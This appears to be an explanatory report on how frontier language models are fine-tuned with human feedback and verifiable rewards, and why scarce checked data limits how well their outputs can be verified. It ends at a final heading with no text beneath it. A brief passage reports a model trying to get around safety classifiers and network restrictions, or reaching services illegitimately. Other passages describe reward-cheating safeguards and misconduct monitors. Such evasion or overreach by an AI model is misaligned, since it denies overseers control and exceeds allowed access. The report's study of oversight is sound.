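# Limits on Fine-Tuning and Human Feedback for Checking Frontier Models, and Why Oversight of Outputs Lags Capability

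## How frontier models are fine-tuned and what it means to check them

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by continuing the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each next token is. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude models. Developers build them in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards.

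Most human judgement about good and bad answers enters in the second phase, through checked outputs, which are responses that a trusted person or procedure has judged for correctness or quality. Developers train on some of these and use others to test how well the training worked.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a programmer at an online shop writes, "The invoice total is wrong when a customer uses a discount code. Please fix it." The shop's software applies a 10 percent discount twice, so a €100 order comes to €81 instead of €90.

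In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing documents. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens, including source code and technical documentation. That much text must contain many bug reports and repairs, some of them wrong. Programs filter the documents for quality and safety, but filtering a document doesn't mean running the code in it, and the training objective rewards predicting a bad fix just as much as predicting a good one. After pretraining alone, a model might answer the shop's programmer with a repair or with a second bug report, since either is a plausible continuation.

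Supervised fine-tuning narrows this down. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to make the tokens in those responses more probable. For the invoice, a demonstration would be the corrected function with a sentence of explanation. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people wrote most of the demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, so the check was the writer's own competence. Two years later, the demonstrations for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, came mainly from other models.

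Programs and models now do much of the checking at this stage too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes several such checks. For graphics-processor code, a program compiled each candidate routine, tested its numerical results and timed it. For recordings of models repairing software, filters flagged any run in which the model edited code without running the tests, and any patch with debugging statements left in. For science questions, a judge model (a language model that grades model outputs) screened the samples for format and quality of reasoning.

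Demonstrations give the model good answers to copy, but they do not rank the answers it writes itself, so developers also collect comparisons. Suppose the model writes two fixes for the invoice. One deletes the duplicated discount, and the other rewrites the whole function with a friendly explanation but gets the rounding wrong. A person checks both and picks one, but the comparison records only which fix they preferred, and someone in a hurry may well prefer the second. Anthropic still engages crowd workers to select preferences this way, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

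### Turning comparisons into a score

People can't compare every pair of responses that training will produce, so developers train a reward model to predict human judgements and use it to score outputs no person has seen. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

The standard way to fit it uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength *p*. The chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is then A's share of the total:

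P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Write each strength as exp(*r*), where the score *r* can be any number, and divide top and bottom by the strength of A. The result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In words, the wider the gap between two scores, the more lopsided people's choices will be. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means that about 73 percent of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent.

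To train the reward model, developers take each recorded comparison and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen fix 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the parameters hardly change. If it scores the rejected fix 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. Lambert derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so minimizing it over the whole dataset finds the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable.

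This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes this as a limit on what the data can reveal, because comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. A high score therefore does not mean that a response is right. If both fixes are broken, the annotator still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Chi and colleagues use the term "ground truth reward function" for the score that generates people's choices, so a fix that this function scores highly may still leave the invoice wrong.

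The formula also scores all responses on a single scale, but human preferences do not always fit one. They drift, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular for complex material, as the slides of *Lecture 8* in the textbook's companion course point out. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of single scores can reproduce their choices.

### Reinforcement learning against the score, or against a test

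Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person for each judgement. The language model writes several fixes for the invoice (NVIDIA's engineers sample 16 responses per prompt), the reward model scores each, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This is reinforcement learning. The usual objective is to maximise

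average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Developers use the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

In the ideal solution, which Chi and colleagues give, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(*r*/β). So this kind of training reweights what the starting model could already write. At β = 1, if one fix scores 2 points above another, training multiplies its relative probability by about 7.4; at β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. An error in the score changes these probabilities as much as a real difference in quality would, and it can do so without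 anyone looking at the fixes.

Running the code can catch a bug instead. A verifiable reward is a reward that a program computes, for instance with a unit test, an answer match or a proof checker. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and must finish with 77. A script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the other, the model is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and its code must give known outputs for known inputs.

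NVIDIA extended this to whole software projects when training *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The model issues commands in a copy of the project for up to 200 turns, then submits a patch. A verifier runs hidden tests and returns pass or fail. Some setups give partial credit, but many do not. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses programming tasks with up to 50 tests, and a program that fails even one scores zero.

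Even automatic checks need protection against cheating. NVIDIA's engineers deleted all later versions of the project from the model's working copy and blocked downloads from GitHub so that the model couldn't find and copy the official fix. They also acknowledge that the pass-or-fail reward sometimes credits or penalises an attempt wrongly.

Current recipes combine rewards from verifiers and reward models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran one round of reinforcement learning that scored each sample with its own checker, either a verifier or a reward model. To train a specialist reasoning model, the company then scored code by running tests and used a judge model to verify answers in mathematics and science.

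Specialists of this sort are recent. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how several laboratories have replaced the single pipeline of 2022 with training many specialists and merging them into one model. In the merging step, the final model writes its own fix for the invoice and is graded on each token by the probability the software specialist assigns to it. No tests are run in this step, but the released model still benefits indirectly from the hidden tests because they shaped the specialist.

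These details come from developers who publish their training methods. The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives little detail on method beyond the fact that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer. OpenAI does disclose one check that continues after release, an automated monitor on all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers. The monitor is meant to catch misconduct, so the shop still has to check for itself whether the €100 order now comes to €90.

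### Ground truth and its substitutes

All these checks approximate ground truth, which is the verdict the best available check would give, however much time and money it took. For the invoice, that check might be a week's review by engineers who know the shop's pricing rules. That is too slow for training. The first round of reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3.5 Super took 120 updates with a batch of 8,192, which means at least 983,000 responses had to be scored. Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, which is any quick, inexpensive score used in place of ground truth.

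A reward model is a proxy by design. Lambert explains that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a response, so preference data stands in for one. A verifiable reward can be closer to ground truth. For the sum of the primes it matches ground truth, at least for the final number. A test suite misses any case its author didn't think of. If no hidden test combines a discount code with a gift card, a patch that breaks such orders passes. Lambert and collaborators had planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but they chose "verifiable" because in code many different answers can satisfy a check, and there is no single true answer to compare them to.

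Judge models call for even more caution than reward models. A reward model is trained on recorded human choices, while a judge model's verdict is itself a language model output that someone has to check.

### What "the model is correct" can mean

People who call a model correct may mean that it got a single answer right, that it answers correctly at a certain rate, or that it answers correctly on every possible input. Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

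The claim that this patch fixes this bug is about a single answer, so a good enough check of the patch is all the evidence it needs. That check can be very strong. If the shop had a formal specification of its pricing rules, a proof checker could confirm that the patched function obeys them for every order anyone could place. But the proof would apply only to this patch and wouldn't show how well the model will do on the next bug.

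One example of a rate claim is that the model correctly fixes 85 percent of the bugs that this shop's programmers submit. Supporting it requires a defined mix of tasks, a random sample from that mix, and a verdict on each sampled answer, either from ground truth or from a check with a known error rate. The tasks must also be new to the model, because a model could memorise its training data, and a perfect score on that data would guarantee nothing about new data (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Choosing among several models by their test scores causes a similar problem, because the choice itself is then fitted to the test set.

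Sampling also leaves a margin of error. In Hanada's example, a coin lands heads 17 times in 20. The best single estimate of its chance of heads is 85 percent, but values from about 70 to 95 percent also fit the result fairly well. The same arithmetic applies to 17 good fixes out of 20.

Published figures that appear to give a model's general failure rate can have a narrower meaning. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Those completions came from Anthropic's internal use, and the figure counts only the attempts that monitoring caught. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. These tests are useful for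 comparing two models, but they cannot show how often an ordinary user will encounter an error.

The universal claim is that the model answers every input correctly. A single failure refutes it, but even a very large sample without failures can't establish it. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Establishing the universal claim would require testing every possible prompt or proving it from the model's parameters. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test. A proof would need a formal statement of what counts as right for every request. That is conceivable for an invoice, but no one knows how to write such a statement for a request to explain opportunity cost to a beginner.

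### Fine-tuning capacity

Checks also have to steer the model, and fine-tuning capacity limits this. The term has no standard meaning. Sohn, Kwon and colleagues use it in *Memorization Capacity for Additive Fine-Tuning with Small ReLU Networks* (2024) to mean the largest number of samples whose labels can be changed arbitrarily by adding a small network to a frozen pretrained one, while all other samples keep their labels. They prove that changing N labels in a large dataset takes about 3N neurons in a two-layer network and a number proportional to √N in a three-layer one. Their theorems do not cover LoRA, a popular method that trains only small added matrices. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) uses the related phrase "LoRA capacity" for the capacity of those matrices to reproduce text exactly, including passwords and legal clauses.

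Both notions measure storage and take the labels as given. When checks are scarce, the supply of labels also matters. Fine-tuning capacity can therefore be defined more widely as how much checked information a fine-tuning run can put into a model. This depends on the labels available, the information each label carries and the parameters trained.

Each label requires a person's time or a program run. The mathematical analysis in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) allows the learner only a limited number of noisy reward readings and treats them as the main demand on resources. A preference between two fixes or a pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, while a written correction can carry far more. If N labels carry at most *b* bits each, and P trained parameters store at most *c* bits each, the run can take in no more than the smaller of N ×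 *b* and P × *c* bits from the labels. A specialist's token-by-token grades during merging do not raise N × *b*, because nobody has checked the grades.

Developers have a limited supply of trustworthy checks, which must provide both the labels for steering a model and the samples that support claims about how often it behaves in a given way. People will use the model for almost everything, including invoices, diagnoses, contracts and proofs, and no one will have seen their requests in advance. How far can the checks steer such a model, and how far can they certify it?

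## How much checked data exists, and how much use it has to cover

Several developers have published how many human judgements went into training a model, but they count them in different units. One paper counts prompts, another counts pairs of responses, and another counts single lines of a calculation, so a bigger total does not always mean more checking.

### The published counts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's responses to roughly 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a reward model scored the responses.

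The number of prompts, 33,000, is a better guide to how much checking took place than the number of comparisons, which is much larger. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset therefore holds roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, but pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They got better results by treating each prompt's pairs as one unit.

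A year later OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels on mathematical reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the individual steps of a solution as right, wrong or ambiguous, which is more informative than one verdict on the whole answer. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons and 27,540 demonstrations written by people. Meta stopped commissioning demonstrations after its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. It moved the annotators' time to comparisons.

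The largest of these counts is for Llama 3. Meta's model card, published in April 2024, lists "over 10M human-annotated examples" of fine-tuning data, alongside public instruction datasets. The card doesn't define an example or separate comparisons from demonstrations. The full paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), followed three months later, and its table of preference data gives percentages where the Llama 2 table gave counts. General English makes up 82 percent of the comparisons, coding 7 percent, reasoning and tool use 6 percent, and other languages 5 percent. The table gives no total, so Meta's running count ends in the summer of 2024. Outsiders have even less information about today's leading closed models.

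By 2024 people were also supplying a smaller share of fine-tuning data. Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models, including more than 2.7 million coding examples. Human annotations made up 2.4 percent of its multilingual demonstrations.

A published count also overstates how many labels a developer uses. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. In 2022, Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the crowd worker had expressed only the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, according to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

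Labels go out of date as well. The Llama 2 researchers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the chat model starts to write differently, so they collected fresh comparisons before each round of training. Llama 3 went through six such rounds. Its reward model learned from all the comparisons available at the time, but the language model trained mainly on the latest batches.

### What one check costs

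A person can choose between two short chatbot replies fairly quickly, but professional work takes far longer to judge. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), from the company Sovrano AI, gives an unusually open account of how long. The project recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. They wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, such as a German personnel decision that has to go through a works council, and then graded the answers of six frontier models.

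An expert took about 5 hours to grade all six answers to one question, and two experts graded each set. For 413 questions, that comes to about 4,130 hours (413 × 2 × 5), which agrees with the project's total of more than 4,000. Each answer took an expert about 50 minutes, so one expert could grade fewer than ten in a full working day.

The questions also took a lot of work to write. Each had to be hard enough that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 percent of the author's checklist, and authors needed about 30 attempts on average to write one that hard. As models improve, writing a useful test question therefore takes more work, separate from the work of marking the answers.

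Sovrano AI paid its experts a monthly stipend in line with early-career professional salaries in their own countries. At an assumed rate of €40 an hour, two verdicts on one answer cost about €67. At €200 an hour, a plausible fee for a senior specialist, they cost about €333. Checking ten million answers this thoroughly would cost roughly €670 million at the lower rate. The supply of qualified people may be a tighter limit than money, because the work would take 16.7 million hours, or nearly 10,000 people grading full time for a year.

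Volunteers are much cheaper. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, talk to two models at once and vote for the one they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024, most recently at 1,000 to 2,000 a day. That is enough to rank 50 models by popularity. But a vote records which answer the visitor preferred, and a visitor who asked about an unfamiliar subject may not know which answer was right.

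One way developers ration expensive labels is to choose which solutions people check. Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that their current reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimate that a label on a solution chosen this way is worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Testing this with people would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label the solutions instead.

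Meta's researchers call it largely impractical to have people annotate examples with very long documents, because the work is too tedious. For those examples, they relied mostly on data that earlier Llama models had generated.

For the hardest questions the difficulty is finding anyone who can judge the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that experts specialise more narrowly as problems get harder. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease and still be certain that it isn't a heart condition. They propose collecting these partial verdicts. For a multiple-choice question with K options, a specialist picked at random says only whether the option from their own field is correct. A "no" rules out one option and leaves the others open, so it takes more of them to estimate a model's accuracy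 A as precisely as full answers would:

number of "no" labels = (1 + (K − 2)/A) × number of full labels

With four options, matching one full label takes 3.5 "no" labels if the model is right 80 percent of the time and 5 if it is right half the time. This may be worthwhile where full answers are unobtainable, but the method needs a fixed list of options with a specialist for each, and a business plan or a software patch has no such list.

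### How often checkers agree

A label is only useful if another competent person would probably have given the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3 percent. *TaP* (2025) tested preference labels on 300 samples and found nearly 80 percent agreement between people.

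A simple model turns agreement into a rough error rate. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 72.6 percent then implies that each labeller errs about 16 percent of the time, and 80 percent implies about 11 percent. A majority vote among three labellers would cut a 16 percent error rate to about 7 percent, at three times the price.

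It is optimistic to assume that labellers err independently, because both can miss the same fluent, confident mistake. They then agree on a wrong answer, and extra votes will not help much. The model can also overestimate mistakes, because some disagreements are only about taste.

Disagreement is most common when two responses are similar in quality. Llama 2's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7 percent of their choices when one response was "significantly better", but only 54.7 percent when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, barely above the 50 percent expected from chance. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar pairs. This makes it harder to refine a good model, since two strong answers to the same request will often be hard to rank.

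Experts also disagree about which answers are better. Arnal and colleagues measured how similarly two experts ranked the same six answers, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 is the score expected by chance. The experts' preference rankings scored 0.34. If there were no ties, they agreed on about 67 percent of pairs, slightly less than InstructGPT's contractors did on much easier material. Rankings based on the checklist that came with each question scored higher, at 0.43, probably because a checklist leaves the grader less to decide.

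The experts' own answers did not always pass either. For 33 of the questions, the expert who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it without knowing its source. To pass, an answer needed an average score of 3 out of 5 and had to meet 60 percent of the checklist, a standard the researchers describe as generous. The ideal answers passed 92.4 percent of the time, so graders rejected them about one time in 13. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 56.9 percent of the time on the full set of questions. Grading noise on that scale can't explain the gap between experts and models, but it could easily decide the verdict on any one answer.

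Even in school mathematics, some human labels are unusable. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators had the correct solution and only had to find the first major mistake in the model's version. The researchers still discarded about 20 percent of the data because some annotators agreed too rarely with others or because the problem was ambiguous. That left 1,560 checked solutions.

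### What people ask for

The checked data has to cover everything people do with the models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The daily message count is older. In mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user.

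Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80 percent of them. The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. National Review reports that about 10 percent of messages ask for tutoring or teaching, and that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change text the user has supplied. To check a reply to one of these editing requests, a checker would have to read the user's draft as well.

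Programming accounts for 4.2 percent of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day, or about 105 million. That is ten times the number of examples that people annotated for all of Llama 3. Tutoring accounts for about 250 million messages a day.

None of this includes use of the software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that its developer interfaces were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is more than 21.6 trillion tokens a day, counting both input and output, compared with the little over 15 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

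The mix of checked data does not closely match the mix of use. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and other languages supplied only 5 percent of Llama 3's comparisons, while people use ChatGPT all over the world. Outputs have also grown longer. The responses in Llama 2's comparisons averaged 234 tokens, perhaps a paragraph or two, whereas the answers in *EuroExec* averaged about 7,500 words. Counting outputs without considering their length hides most of the increase in work for the people checking them.

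### The whole stock of checks against one day's messages

These figures allow a rough ratio of checked items to a day's outputs. It rests on the following assumptions:

- The stock of checked items is Meta's 10 million from 2024. A leading laboratory may well hold more by now.
- ChatGPT's users send as many messages each as they did in mid-2025. With 1.2 billion weekly users in place of 700 million, the daily total rises from 2.5 billion to about 4.3 billion.
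- Each message gets one response, and each response counts as one output whatever its length.
- Every label is correct and still applies to the current model.
- Developer traffic is left out.

Ten million checked items equal about 0.23 percent of 4.3 billion daily outputs, or one for every 430. Over a year of constant use, the ratio falls to one in about 156,000. The same assumptions give about 50,000 messages a second, so the size of each published dataset can be expressed as a length of time at ordinary traffic.

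| Checked data | Items | Time for ChatGPT to receive as many messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with ranked responses, Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| Solutions labelled step by step, Lightman and colleagues | 75,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| Comparisons, *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 29 seconds |
| Annotated examples for Llama 3, Meta | over 10 million | about 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Hiring more checkers would not close the gap. If each check took one minute, checking one day's outputs would take about 9 million people working eight hours each. At 50 minutes per check, the time needed for a *EuroExec* answer, it would take about 450 million people.

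The ratio alone, though, makes the problem look worse than it is. It leaves out automated checks, such as the hidden tests NVIDIA used to score patches. More importantly, it counts every request as new, when many are near-duplicates. Developers find this repetition in their own data. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and limited each user to 200. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers grouped similar conversations and kept only those that differed enough from the ones already chosen.

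Coverage, the share of a model's uses that resemble something already checked, is a more useful measure. Suppose a million recurring kinds of request make up 80 percent of a day's messages and the rest are one-offs. Ten checks on each kind would use all 10 million checks and bring coverage to 80 percent, even though the ratio of checks to messages would still be 0.23 percent. The other 20 percent, about 860 million messages a day, would resemble nothing anyone has checked.

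No published figure gives the number of recurring kinds of request, and the topic shares are too broad to determine it. "Practical guidance" includes both a dripping tap and a child's fever, and a good answer about the tap is no evidence that the answer about the fever will be good. How much use the checked data covers also depends on which requests count as similar. Programmers at two shops might send the same sentence about a discount code and a wrong invoice total. One shop's software applies the discount twice, while the other's also applies it to the delivery charge. The checked fix for the first shop would leave the second shop's invoices wrong.

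## How much a fine-tuning run can learn from its checks

When a patch for the invoice bug passes or fails the hidden tests, training uses the result to change how the model writes later patches. How much one result can change the model depends on how much information it contains, and most results contain very little.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits, so an outcome with a 1 in 8 chance carries 3 bits, and one that was almost certain carries almost none.

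### Bits per token and bits per attempt

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a demonstration, so every token can carry information. A model that knew nothing about language would get about 16 bits from each token, because it would be choosing among roughly 100,000 possibilities. After pretraining, most tokens are easy to predict and carry much less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the usual figure at around 1 bit per token, so a corrected invoice function of 500 tokens carries about 500 bits. That is the amount needed to memorise the function exactly, including its variable names and comments, and only part of it concerns the discount.

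A pass/fail reward carries much less. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information per attempt is at most the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 90 percent, a pass carries 0.15 bits of information and a failure carries 3.3 bits. Failures are rare, so the average is only 0.47 bits per check.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits |
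|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 87,700 |

Each check therefore provides little information when developers want to turn a mostly reliable model into a very reliable one. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a model that never succeeds gets none.

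Thinking Machines gives a short proof that policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms, cannot get around this limit. Each update multiplies the change to the parameters that would make an attempt more probable by the advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than average. The model's own output determines that change, so only the advantage depends on the reward. The update therefore cannot contain more information about the reward than the advantage does, and an advantage with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits. The proof does not cover every algorithm. For example, one that also trained the model to predict the error messages its code would produce could learn more from each attempt.

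The same arithmetic applies to human comparisons. Each carries at most one bit, ignoring how strongly the annotator preferred their choice, so the 1,418,091 comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 carry at most about 177 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photographs. Ranking several responses at once yields more per prompt. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to 18.5 bits. The ranking covers 36 pairs but carries fewer than 36 bits because the order of the eight neighbouring pairs determines the rest.

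### Why long tasks make it worse

An attempt at a pass/fail task ends in one verdict however long it is, whereas a demonstration carries more information the longer it runs. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated this gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. Reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem before a program checked the answer, which comes to less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available to a model per hour of training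 by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a training method with a higher ceiling may still teach the model less. Developers can also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a task succeeded almost always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board helps very little. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning works despite the shortage of information because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage limits the breadth of what the model learns.

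Later that year Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, connected the shortage to the amount of computing that training requires. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this estimate rests on few data points, and that better algorithms and training tasks have probably raised the returns since. The objection is reasonable for computing requirements, but it doesn't change the limit on what each check can teach, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit, even if a better algorithm may waste less of it.

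### How much room the weights need

A run also needs somewhere to store what it learns. Researchers can measure how much room it needs by shrinking the part of the model that training may change. The most popular way of doing this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part it trains:

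W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank, and B and A together are called an adapter. Training adjusts *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers at rank 1, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. But the update is very restricted. At rank 1, the adapter can only add a multiple of B's single column to the matrix's output, whatever the input.

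Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, choosing the best learning rate for each. In supervised training, the low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This would be expected if the adapters were running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning.

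The researchers had expected this from counting bits. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model they trained, Llama 3.1 8B, has 3 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives the adapter room for about 6 million bits. Fine-tuning capacity is the smaller of what the rewards supply and what the parameters can hold, so here the rewards set the limit. The same seems to hold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, whose 5.3 million training attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

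### Learning from 13 parameters

If 3 million parameters are more than enough, a smaller adapter should also work. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TinyLoRA to test how few parameters would do. Before training, TinyLoRA fixes a few random directions in which each matrix may change, built from the matrix's strongest components. Training then adjusts only how far to move in each direction. All the layers can share the same few numbers, so the adapter can have as few as one trainable parameter.

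The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model went through the set three times and made four attempts at each problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts, with a reward for each exactly matching answer. With 13 trained parameters of 2 bytes each, the update took up 26 bytes, and the model solved 91 percent of the validation problems. With 120 parameters it solved 95 percent. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

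It is less clear how much the 13 parameters improved the model, because the paper gives two different scores for the model before training. The text gives 76 percent, which makes the gain 15 points. A table of results from a separate run, on harder problems, gives 88.2 percent for the same untrained model and 91.8 percent after training 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the table's baseline from another paper, so a different prompt or scoring method may explain the difference between the two baselines. The table also gives exactly 76.0 percent for a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, which could be a coincidence. If the correct baseline is 88.2 percent, supervised training with 13 parameters made the model worse.

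The effect is larger on harder tests. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. The 40.3 and 55.2 figures also come from the other paper.

In a follow-up, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained ten models from four families in 2,098 runs and found that the gains depended heavily on the model. Training up to four parameters improved the base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families by at most 1.9 points. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on a standard mathematics test with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an ordinary adapter of 81 million parameters. The Instruct version, which Morris and colleagues used, gained only 2.9 points even with an ordinary adapter, because it had already been through reinforcement learning.

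Small updates can work outside mathematics as well. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained an ordinary adapter with reinforcement learning on another Qwen model, this one with 4 billion parameters, and then transferred what it had learned to a TinyLoRA adapter. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the small adapter kept 84 to 97 percent of the larger one's accuracy, although the larger one took up almost 15,000 times as much space when compressed.

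### When more room made things worse

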